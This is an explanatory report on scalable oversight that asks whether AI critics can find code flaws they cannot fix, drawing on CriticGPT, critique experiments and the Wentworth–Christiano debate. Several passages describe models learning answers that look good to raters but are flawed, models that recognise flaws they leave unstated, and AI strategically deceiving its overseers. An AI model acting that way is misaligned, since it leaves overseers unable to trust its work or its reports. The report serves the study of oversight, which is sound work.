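# Can AI critics locate flaws they cannot repair, and does oversight need more?

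## What finding, locating and repairing a flaw mean

In research on AI safety, a critic is an AI model that reads a piece of work and writes down what is wrong with it. Several plans for supervising capable AI systems depend on critics and assume that spotting an error takes less skill than fixing it or producing the work. If so, a critic could help people oversee work that it could not have done itself. Computer programs are convenient for testing this assumption because their flaws are concrete, anyone can run a proposed repair, and decades of records show what human reviewers notice and miss.

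### Code review, and why oversight wants critics

Programmers on a shared project usually work on their own copy of the code and then open a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before anyone merges it into the common version. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this code review as a cycle. The reviewer gathers context, checks whether the logic is right and whether the change brings new risks, and leaves comments. The author revises the code, automated tests typically run again, and the cycle repeats until the reviewer accepts the change. Ordinary code review therefore already separates finding a flaw, which is the reviewer's job, from fixing it, which is the author's.

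Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if people keep overlooking some kind of error, the model may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. With a critic, a person can check one claim about one part of a program instead of searching the whole program for flaws, and Saunders and colleagues count on that check being easier than the search. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) put this idea into practice in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to criticise code, and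 it caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did.

### Five tasks

People say "finding a bug" for several different achievements, and a critic may manage one without the next.

To **detect** a flaw is to judge correctly that a piece of work contains one, without saying where. A test of detection must include both flawed and sound work, because a reviewer that always answers "flawed" would get a perfect score on flawed work alone. Saunders and colleagues defined this yes-or-no question as a separate task from writing a critique, and trained the same models on both. The models were better at answering the question than at writing critiques. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), they "know about" some problems that they can't or don't put into words.

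To **locate** a flaw is to say which part of the work is wrong and what is wrong with it. Researchers count an answer as successful if it matches a known flaw, but they define a match in different ways. McAleese and colleagues asked people whether a critique described a particular bug, often one that a contractor had planted. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) used a simpler measure, comparing the places a tool pointed to with fault locations taken from a reference fix. This measure gives a tool credit for naming the right function even if it doesn't explain the fault. It can also reject reasonable answers, because many bugs have more than one sensible place to fix them. In *Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), coding agents looked for bugs without any bug report, and some of their successful repairs did not match the recorded location at all.

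To **demonstrate** a flaw is to back it with evidence that others can check, such as an input that triggers it. Li and colleagues asked for tests that fail on the original program and pass with the agent's own patch, and a separate AI judge decided whether every bug the agent claimed had such a test. Even a good test shows only that the program departs from what the test expects, so a person still has to judge whether that expectation is right.

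To **repair** is to change the work so that the flaw is gone and nothing else breaks. The usual evidence is that tests that failed before the change now pass, and tests that passed before still pass. Tests check only some of a program's behaviour, so a change that passes all the available tests, called a plausible patch, may still be wrong.

To **certify** is to establish that no flaw remains, which is a different kind of claim from the other four. A single bad input proves a flaw, while certification covers every input the program could receive. Passing every test doesn't establish this, and neither does a review with no comments. A mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification comes closest, but the specification itself may be wrong. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), by the engineers behind OpenAI's automatic code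 reviewer, calls over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### One file-path check, five ways

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced CriticGPT with a small example that happens to separate the tasks well. The assignment was to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses anything outside the directory `/safedir`. It came from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, who set it to 47 programmers, most of them students. With shorter variable names, the check that ChatGPT wrote is this:

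```
file = os.path.abspath(path)
safe = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
if not file.startswith(safe):
    raise FileAccessError(...)
```

The first two lines turn each path into a full path from the root of the file system. The third refuses the request unless the file's path begins with the characters `/safedir`.

A reviewer who said only "this is insecure" would have detected the problem without locating it. CriticGPT identified the `startswith` line and said the check could be bypassed with a similarly named directory or a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another location. Both are real weaknesses, so CriticGPT located two flaws. It demonstrated neither, since its comment contains no runnable input, but the inputs are easy to supply. The path `/safedir_old/notes.txt` begins with `/safedir` but is in another directory. If `/safedir` contains a link called `out` that leads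 to `/etc`, then `/safedir/out/passwd` passes the check and gives access to a system file.

For a repair, CriticGPT suggested applying `os.path.commonpath` to the two full paths that the code had already computed, "or a more robust method". According to Python's *os.path* documentation, `commonpath` returns the longest path that its inputs share, and it compares whole directory names where `startswith` compares characters. The paths `/safedir` and `/safedir_old/notes.txt` share only the root, so the new check rejects the second one. But the check still misses the link. The function `abspath` simplifies the text of a path, for instance by collapsing the `..` that means "one directory up", but it does not follow links, so `/safedir/out/passwd` still appears to be under `/safedir` and passes the check. To follow the link, the code would have to apply `realpath` to both paths before comparing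 them.

| Requested path | Right outcome | Original check | With `commonpath` | With `realpath`, then `commonpath` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | open | opens | opens | opens |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | refuse | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| `/safedir_old/notes.txt` | refuse | **opens** | refuses | refuses |
| `/safedir/out/passwd` (`out` links to `/etc`) | refuse | **opens** | **opens** | refuses |

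The suggested function therefore removes the first weakness but not the second. It is a plausible patch, because it would have passed a test suite that included the first three rows but not the fourth. CriticGPT explained the flaw better than it explained how to fix it. Its phrase "a more robust method" could cover the `realpath` version, but a programmer who used the one function the comment names would fix only the first weakness and might well believe they had fixed both.

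The last column does not guarantee anything either. By default, `realpath` stops resolving a path at the first part it cannot evaluate, and according to Python's documentation, the result may then still contain links. Somebody could also replace a harmless file with a link after the check but before the program opens the file. The critique leaves out another possible flaw. Python has no built-in error called `FileAccessError`, and the visible code never defines one. If the rest of the program does not define it either, a forbidden request still fails, but with an error about an undefined name, which code written to catch the intended error will miss.

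This case is also an easy one for a critic, because both weaknesses are in one line. OpenAI limited the CriticGPT work to errors that a reviewer can point out in one place, but many real bugs are spread over several places.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Scoring a reviewer requires a list of known flaws, called the reference set. Suppose the list for a program has five flaws, and a reviewer files four reports, three of which match different flaws on the list. Recall is the share of known flaws that the reviewer finds, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Precision is the share of its reports that match, here 3 of 4, or 75%. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, where *P* is the set of reported places and *G* is the reference set, recall is |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*G*| and precision is |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P*|.

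The fourth report may be a false alarm, meaning a report of a flaw that does not exist. Or it may describe a real flaw that was missing from the list, in which case there were six flaws, the reviewer found four of them, and its precision was 100%.

In the file-path example, CriticGPT's scores depend heavily on which flaws are in the reference set. Perry and colleagues' security rubric names two attacks on the function, `..` and symbolic links. ChatGPT's code already stops the first, so a scorer who used only that rubric would look for one flaw, the weakness to symbolic links. CriticGPT would get full recall (1 of 1) but a precision of only 1 in 2, because its correct remark about similarly named directories matches nothing on the list. If the list also included that weakness and the undefined error, assuming the error really is undefined, the same critique would have perfect precision and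 a recall of 2 in 3. Trębacz and colleagues faced the same limit because their test set contained only issues that people had already identified, so the reviewer could get no credit for finding new ones.

Recall and precision tend to pull against each other. McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a critique makes, the likelier it is to catch a given bug and the likelier it is to include an invented one. How far to go depends on what a wasted report costs. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of showing someone a report as

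P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a correct report saves an hour of later debugging, checking any report takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five minutes in lost concentration. A reviewer that is right three times in four then saves about 34 minutes per report, while one that is right once in five loses two minutes per report.

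### The question as a two-by-two table

Each real flaw given to a critic falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the critic locates it and whether the critic repairs it. This report's first question is about the flaws that the critic locates but does not repair.

Shi and colleagues' results allow a rough version with real counts. In one of their settings, a tool called AutoFL used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to explore the code behind a failing test and list the methods (named blocks of code) most likely to be at fault. A repair agent running on the same model then received the list and tried to fix the bug. The bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs. The group sizes and repair rates work out like this for 852 of them, counting a bug as located if a right method came first on the list:

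| | Repaired | Not repaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located | 426 | 112 | 538 |
| Not located | 197 | 117 | 314 |
| Total | 623 | 229 | 852 |

Overall, the model located 63% of the bugs and repaired 73%. Although it repaired more bugs than it located, there were 112 bugs, 13% of the total, that it located but did not repair. For oversight, the more telling figure is probably the share of unrepaired bugs that it located, since the model has no working fix to offer for these. It located 112 of the 229 unrepaired bugs, or 49%.

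We cannot calculate the share of unrepaired flaws that a critic located from its overall location and repair rates, because those rates don't show how often it both located and repaired the same flaw. Suppose two critics each locate six out of ten flaws and repair four. If the first repairs only flaws it located, then it located two of the six flaws it did not repair. If the second repairs two flaws it located and two it did not, then it located four of the six it left unrepaired.

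The Defects4J counts fit the definitions only loosely, and the differences mostly favour the model. Every bug came with a failing test, so detection and much of the demonstration were already done. "Located" means only that the model named a right method, not that it explained what was wrong inside it. "Repaired" means that the benchmark's tests passed, so a patch that is plausible but wrong can count. Two facts help explain the 197 bugs in the "repaired, not located" cell. For some of them, a right method appeared further down the list. The agent could also search the code for itself, and in about 99% of all its runs it reached a file that the reference fix changes.

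Whether a critic "cannot" repair a flaw depends on the attempts, tools and time it is allowed. The agent had one attempt at each bug, so "not repaired" means only that this attempt failed. With another attempt or a larger budget, it might have repaired some of the 112 bugs.

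## The case that flaws are easier to find than to fix

The 112 bugs that a model located but did not repair would not surprise people who want critics for oversight, because they believe that judging work takes less skill than doing it, in programming and nearly everywhere else. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls this "a very general principle that holds across many domains". Leike was then leading alignment research at OpenAI and is a co-author of both the 2022 critique paper and the CriticGPT paper. He points out that sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build.

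Leike's figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes its authors more than 1,000 hours and its reviewers about twelve, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would agree more than 60% of the time. But the agreement was still above chance, so the reviewers learned something real about the papers in a small fraction of the time it took to produce them.

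None of these examples involves repair, though. Fixing a bug in a program that mostly works is usually a much smaller job than writing the program. So "judging is easier than making" doesn't imply "finding is easier than fixing" without a further argument.

### One bad input against all inputs

The further argument starts from the fact that one bad input proves a flaw, whereas certifying a program requires covering every input. Anyone who claims a flaw can therefore offer one input as a witness, computer scientists' term for a short piece of evidence that settles a claim. The path `/safedir_old/notes.txt` is a witness against the file check that ChatGPT wrote. A beginner can run the function on that path, see it open a file it should refuse, and be sure of the flaw without knowing how anyone thought of the path.

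A single example like this can't prove that a repair works. The new check has to reject that path, the symbolic link and every other way out of the directory, while still allowing access to everything inside. CriticGPT's suggested fix, `commonpath`, blocked one bad input but not another. If this case is typical, a critic can know enough to prove that a flaw exists but not enough to fix it, and a person who knows less than the critic can still check the proof.

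Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, applied the argument to a language model that writes an entire code base. People would miss subtle bugs in it, but if a second model named the line and the input that triggers the bug, he expected "a much easier time evaluating whether that is actually a bug" than finding it himself. He sorted tasks into levels, starting with those whose results people can judge alone, such as checking a reported bug. Second-level tasks are those whose results people can judge with help from an assistant trained only on first-level tasks. Writing the code base would be a second-level task, provided the assistant found all the bugs, even if the person supervising could never have written the code.

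The witness argument explains why a flaw is easy to check once somebody has pointed it out, but not how hard it is to find. Some witnesses are also long. Leike agreed in the same talk that proving a bug may take a complicated test case, and that people might then need another assistant to check the test for mistakes.

He has also named exceptions to the principle. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled data contains one. A more awkward exception for code review is a program that might be malicious, which nobody can safely run before reviewing it. In his 2022 post, Leike allows that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it, which would be the reverse of what the plan needs.

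### The analogy with complexity theory

Saunders and colleagues restate the argument in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and it was still open when *Quanta Magazine* published *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* in December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, which would mean that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find.

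In the analogy, a person can do only polynomial-time work, while a model has unlimited computing power. Let V(q, a, c) = 1 mean that the person, given a question q, an answer a and a critique c, recognises that c describes a real flaw. Then:

- answer a is flawed if ∃c V(q, a, c) = 1 (there is a critique that the person would accept);
- answer a is sound if ∀c V(q, a, c) = 0 (there is no such critique);
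- a sound answer exists if ∃a′ ∀c V(q, a′, c) = 0.

A critic has to find only one critique c, while whoever writes or repairs the answer has to find an answer a′ that survives every critique. The second task is therefore one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes extending above NP in which each level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". Saunders and colleagues place training methods in the same hierarchy. Training a model to imitate people stays within P, because people have to solve the problem themselves. Training it on people's grades of its answers can reach NP. If a trained critic helps people grade, training can reach the next level, Σ₂ᵖ, although people still do nothing harder than recognise a good critique. Further levels would need critics of critiques.

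3-SAT, one of the paper's test tasks, is an especially clear example of a problem where flaws are easier to find than to fix. The solver receives a list of clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables, and must choose values that meet at least one condition in every clause. In one wrong answer, *a* and *f* were false and *g* was true, which violates the clause "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*". Finding the violated clause takes one pass through the list, and checking the critique means looking up three values. Repairing the answer is harder because making *f* true would satisfy this clause but could break others that require *f* to be false. No known method efficiently finds valid values for every solvable list, and one exists only if P = NP.

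Assuming that P and NP differ, locating a flaw in 3-SAT is easier than repairing it, but it is much less clear how far this carries over to programs. The critic in 3-SAT has the complete list of requirements and can test them one at a time, which a code reviewer can almost never do. The analogy also assumes a model with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show how capable a critic needs to be to find c. If P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P, and checking, finding and repairing would all count as easy in this coarse sense. Even a proof that they differ would apply only to the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, and an ordinary pull request may be very different from those.

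### A proof that a machine can check

The clearest example of a proof being easier to check than to find came in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (*Understanding AI*, 2026) reported that Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. After several independent checks, the communities certified it as correct the day after its release.

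Two things made the checking easy. The first is that the hypothesis can be stated exactly in a few lines of Lean. The hypothesis is that every zero of a particular function, apart from some well-understood ones, lies on a particular line. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches what mathematicians mean, but they don't have to read the other 17 million lines. The second is a mechanical checker, which accepts a step only if fixed rules allow it, however long the proof is or plausible the step looks. In 2022, Leike had used the same arrangement, a system that writes proofs with a proof checker behind it, as an example of AI research help that people could safely trust.

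Lean also sharply separates finding flaws from fixing them. The checker rejects a bad proof step and reports where it stopped, even though it cannot prove the theorem on its own. But this works only because the proof's author has spelled out everything in tiny steps. Most software comes with neither an exact statement of what it should do nor a proof that it does it. In the file-path assignment, for instance, the programmer had to work out what the rule implies for links. A critic of ordinary code has to guess at the requirements before it can show that the code breaks them, so we need experiments to find out whether critics help in practice.

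### Saunders and colleagues: critiques of summaries

In the first large experiment, Saunders and colleagues collected over 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 short stories, encyclopaedia entries and web articles, each asking for a summary of one aspect of the text. They then trained GPT-3-style language models to imitate how people write a summary, judge whether it has any flaw, write a critique, judge whether the critique is helpful, and revise the summary. For instance, when one model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, a useful critique was that the story is set in a video game.

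To test whether critiques help people, the researchers asked paid workers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half the time, the workers saw eight critiques from the best model, minus duplicates, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The same model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others in good faith. The same people also wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that they tried to hide.

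With the critiques, workers found about 50% more flaws in about the same amount of time. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions.

A longer list of complaints is weak evidence by itself, because people who see eight suggestions may well accept a few bad ones. The misleading summaries give a better test, since their writers had recorded the flaw they were hiding. Workers found that flaw 45% of the time with eight critiques to help them and 27% of the time without, so even with help they missed it more often than not. The writers also judged the workers' other complaints and considered 71% of them valid with help and 73% without, so the critiques did not seem to make workers noticeably more likely to accept bad complaints.

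Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. The share of summaries in which workers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. Over this range, then, the models' ability to criticise kept up with their ability to write, which matters for oversight. But the best model's critiques were still clearly less helpful than people's, and the trend was less regular on the paper's artificial tasks, such as addition and 3-SAT. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to regard the trend as a fundamental law, and they didn't know if it would hold under reinforcement learning.

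They also wanted to know whether the critiques contained everything the models could recognise. Comparing a summary with a yes-or-no judgement and a written critique is awkward, so they measured how much each ability could improve the model's output:

| Ability | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Generation (G) | The average quality of one answer |
| Discrimination (D) | The quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own yes-or-no judgement |
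| Critique (C) | The quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by a person who sees a critique of each and rates how valid and severe it is |

If D is higher than C, the model can pick out poor answers that its critiques fail to expose. On summaries, D was higher by about the same margin at every model size, so nobody could count on scale to close the gap. This gap is the evidence behind the suggestion that models may know of flaws they do not state. Its size is harder to interpret, because a model can learn that a certain writing style tends to go with flawed answers, and then choose well without knowing of any particular flaw. On addition and on a reading test, C was higher, probably because a perfect checker had confirmed which critiques were valid, while the yes-or-no judgement got no such help.

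Leike thought the gap was surprisingly small and wrote that his team had since struggled to produce a clean example of it, even with a set of programs made for the purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training from human feedback and had once worked with the OpenAI team, commented on the paper. He described AI that helps people notice subtle problems in AI behaviour as a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems, and thought the paper was probably the best published example of it so far. He also thought the help was small and did not yet show convincingly that the approach would work in practice. Part of the problem was that people could judge a summary on their own in about ten minutes, so they had little need of an assistant.

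### McAleese and colleagues: critiques of code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues moved to a harder task and a stronger model. To train CriticGPT, they paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors could consult an AI critic while they worked, and were supposed to use only bugs that it missed at least once in three tries. The contractors then compared and rated several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that got high ratings. Because the contractors already knew about one bug, they could check whether a critique had caught it, which is much easier than judging an obscure complaint about unfamiliar code.

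The tests used two sets of bugs, each biased in a different way. Inserted bugs were planted in the same way as the training bugs, so CriticGPT had trained on many like them, but they were more severe than the natural bugs and harder for people to see. Natural bugs were real ChatGPT mistakes that a person had noticed during ordinary data collection. They were closer to what models really get wrong, but the set left out every mistake that people had overlooked, which is where oversight most needs a critic.

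Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time on natural bugs and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. These figures measure overall preference, not the share of bugs found. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both mentioned the inserted bugs far more often than the human reviewers did.

The reviewers came from the group that OpenAI paid to help train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each example. They could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse than the model mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes did not know the software library involved. They acknowledge that a specialist who knew the library might well have beaten the model. For oversight, though, the reviewers that a company actually employs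 may be the more useful comparison.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. It did so less than ChatGPT but much more than people did, and the paper calls the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints "still quite high". To manage the trade-off between recall and false alarms, McAleese and colleagues built a way to choose a critique's length. The program made CriticGPT quote a piece of the code and comment on it, kept the most promising of several attempts, and repeated this until it had 28 candidate critiques. It then picked the one with the highest value of

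predicted rating + *k* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *k* makes a critique longer and more thorough but produces more false alarms. The paper describes this trade-off but cannot identify the best setting, because that depends on how false alarms affect the people who read them and the models later trained on those people's ratings.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented problems, a combination that no setting of *k* achieved for the model alone. They were also much more thorough than critiques people wrote without help. So the people mostly served as a filter, which is their role in the witness argument.

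CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that far. But the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% has no such filter, so the fourfold difference does not show how much the critiques helped people notice flaws.

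McAleese and colleagues also revisited the gap between recognising flaws and stating them. They trained models to predict whether somebody had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A yes-or-no judgement is therefore not a reliable measure of what a model can detect, since writing a critique can reveal flaws that the judgement misses.

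The most direct test of the oversight claim gave the weakest result. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to choose the correct one without running any code. Those who saw a critic's comments did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Looking back in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". McAleese and colleagues suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to such hard problems, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique, and it could not spot the bugs. The contractors therefore could not benefit from how easy a bug is to check once it has been located.

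### What followed, and the missing repair test

Both papers are now out of date as measures of what AI can do. CriticGPT read one short block of code at a time and could not open other files in a project. By 2025, OpenAI was using an automatic code reviewer, and the agents that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 searched whole programs. Progress has been slower on tasks where no test can settle whether an answer is right. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team had made little headway on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though its research on scalable oversight had focused on them for much of 2025. He wasn't sure why, but his best guess was that more reasoning did not help with the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable answers, so its methods had nothing to add.

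Neither paper measured whether the critic could have repaired what it flagged. Saunders and colleagues came closest by having models revise their summaries in response to critiques. People preferred the large models' revisions to the originals, while small models gained little or nothing. But the study compared whole summaries and averaged the results, and a revised summary can win because it reads better or includes an extra detail, even if the flaw the critique identified is still there. On two of the artificial tasks, a valid critique had to include the fix. It had to give the correct digit as well as the wrong one for a sum, and the right answer for a reading test.

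McAleese and colleagues did not ask CriticGPT for corrected programs. They could have done so fairly easily for the inserted bugs, since they had the code from before the contractors added them. Asking CriticGPT to fix each inserted bug it had caught, and comparing how the fixed and original programs behaved, would have filled in the top row of the two-by-two table. Without that step, their results are equally consistent with a critic that could have repaired nearly everything it reported and one that could have repaired almost nothing.

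## The case that finding flaws is the harder part

A bug can take days to find and a minute to fix. If most flaws are like that, a critic good enough to find them could usually repair them too, and would not help much in overseeing work beyond its own ability. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued the sceptical side most persistently. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that P versus NP concerns problems whose answers are easy to check, so it can support at most the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

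His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that stops is trivial, since one that prints "hello" will do. But no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. You can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but one that is still running after a year might stop the next day. Repairing a program can even be easier than finding out whether it has this flaw. A programmer who only needs the program to stop can limit the number of steps without learning whether the original would have run forever.

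Paul Christiano replied that Wentworth was comparing an easy case of making something with a borderline case of judging it. Anyone who needs a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make a twelve-inch one, but checking that a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough takes very precise instruments. It makes more sense to ask for a taller pile, and a supervisor can likewise send back a program that is too hard to judge. This works as long as the supervisor knows that they can't judge it. Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for work that seems fine and isn't. Even without an adversary, a code reviewer is in a worse position than the author, because the author chooses an approach they understand and the reviewer has to judge whatever the author chose.

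### A short witness can take a long search

Finding a witness can take a long time. Suppose a function takes two 32-bit whole numbers and gives a wrong answer for exactly one pair. That pair is the witness, but there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, and a computer testing a billion a second would need up to 585 years to find it. The repair might change a single character. Reading the code is usually much quicker than trying every input, but the reader has to understand the code well enough to see what is special about that pair, and by then the fix is often obvious.

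Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on cryptography, gave the real example of AES, a widely used encryption standard, in a 2022 discussion of Leike's post *a minimal viable product for alignment*. Dai guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, for instance by discovering the kinds of attack it must resist. Even then, Dai added, nobody knew how to prove AES secure. Christiano thought there was "basically no question" that recognising good ciphers is easier than inventing them, and that recognising an attack is easier than devising one. They disagreed partly because Dai was counting the long search for attacks and Christiano the check at the end of it.

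Like Leike, Christiano would leave the search to a model. He asked Wentworth for a counterexample, a piece of software with a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone has explained it. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice real counterexamples. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. He added that if people can't follow the explanation of a vulnerability, its finder can still prove it exists by attacking the system.

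For software, Christiano seems to have the stronger argument, because a working attack is convincing even to someone who doesn't understand it. But this only makes the person's job easier, and the critic still has to find the flaw. If finding it takes more skill than repairing it, a critic that succeeds could probably have written the fix as well.

### Flaws that no line shows

Some flaws are omissions. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), models turned business questions into structured specifications, and a program built interactive charts from them. One question was about transactional emails only, but the specification left out that filter, so the chart used every email in the data. Adding the filter would fix the error, but because the specification was valid and the chart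 looked normal, a reviewer could notice the error only by going back to the question.

The question in that case at least included the requirement, but Wentworth worries more about requirements that nobody has stated. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that most of the things in his house are worse than they need to be, in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. In the comments, he describes getting a sore neck at his desk and only later working out that the screen was at an awkward angle. He sees the same difficulty in checking a contractor's code. Tools exist for proving that a program meets a specification, but he expects writing down what he wants in their language to take at least as much work as writing the code, assuming he even knows what he wants. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, he says that trial and error doesn't help either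 if the client cannot tell that anything is wrong.

One commenter objected that Wentworth had shown only that checking is not *easy*, when the disputed claim is that it is *easier than making*. On this view, a hidden fault in a refrigerator matters only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the fault. This is a good defence of the broad claim about judging and making, but it gives much less support to the claim that finding a flaw is easier than fixing it, since Wentworth can simply move his screen once he knows why his neck hurts.

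A better reply might be that a critic can ask the person what they wanted. If it wrote "this chart includes marketing emails; did you want that?", the person could answer at once, even if they had never thought of the question. A review posted under Wentworth's outsourcing article makes the related argument that understanding an idea must be easier than inventing it, because otherwise even someone with a correct solution could not persuade anybody. But questions like the one about emails help only if there are few of them. Any sizeable program reflects hundreds of choices that nobody specified, and if a critic asked about them all, the one that mattered would be hard to find.

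### No short proof that nothing is wrong

Certifying work means ruling out every flaw, and Wentworth argues that reviewing papers looks easy only because nobody expects reviewers to do this. If missing a problem meant a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI needs only a "meaningful probability" of catching each problem. These standards are very different, because a reviewer with an independent 80% chance of finding each of ten flaws will find all ten only about 11% of the time.

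Another commenter asked how a supervisor gets from "here is a problem" to "this does what you want". Fixing each reported flaw is enough only if a critic that stops reporting flaws is good evidence that none remain, and that is in doubt. According to Wentworth, a single property is enough to block the plan if people's survival depends on it and nobody can verify it. His examples include whether an AI is strategically deceiving people.

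Leike answered in the 2022 discussion that a supervisor should reject anything doubtful. As long as bad work rarely gets through, the supervisor can discard a lot of good work, because AI can always produce more. He thought people were unlikely to manage this unaided and was more optimistic about people with AI assistance. Another option is to restrict what authors may submit. Many websites don't let users enter HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler notation that is much easier to keep safe.

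This argument limits how much we can trust a review that finds no flaws, but it doesn't show that finding flaws is harder than repairing them, since there is no short proof that a repair works either.

Research papers have all of these difficulties, so Leike's conference figures are less reassuring than they seem. Two committees can agree about a paper after reading it for a few hours and both be wrong. In psychology, researchers spent years building on published findings that later failed to replicate. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* accepts that grading research is easier than producing it but warns that the advantage "might be small", since AI will make reasonable points about questions that human experts have debated without settling. A small advantage may not be enough for a plan that relies on people grading AI research.

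### Early experiments on self-correction

The first experiments asked language models to correct their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to do this on reasoning problems when they had only their own judgement to rely on. In the same year, Tyen and colleagues tested finding and correcting mistakes separately in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them!* Their models were poor at locating a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could often correct it once told where it was, as Wentworth's side would predict.

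Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, asked whether models can at least recognise their own better answers. They had a model answer each question several times and then choose the best of its answers. If *S*gen is the average score of an answer picked at random and *S*disc the average score of the answer the model chose, the benefit of judging is

DG-DIFF = *S*disc − *S*gen.

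A benefit of zero means that the model chose no better than at random. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, the benefit was not significantly above zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because choosing between a model's answers cannot help when all of them are right or all are wrong. The strongest models, including GPT-4 Turbo, also showed a small benefit on nearly every task, and the experiment did not involve any repair.

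*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 17 models answered questions, judged answers and corrected them, on tasks from arithmetic to programming. The three abilities rose together roughly linearly, so the good critics were mostly models that were also good at the tasks. But weaker models sometimes judged a stronger model's answers better than the stronger model did, which should encourage supporters of oversight.

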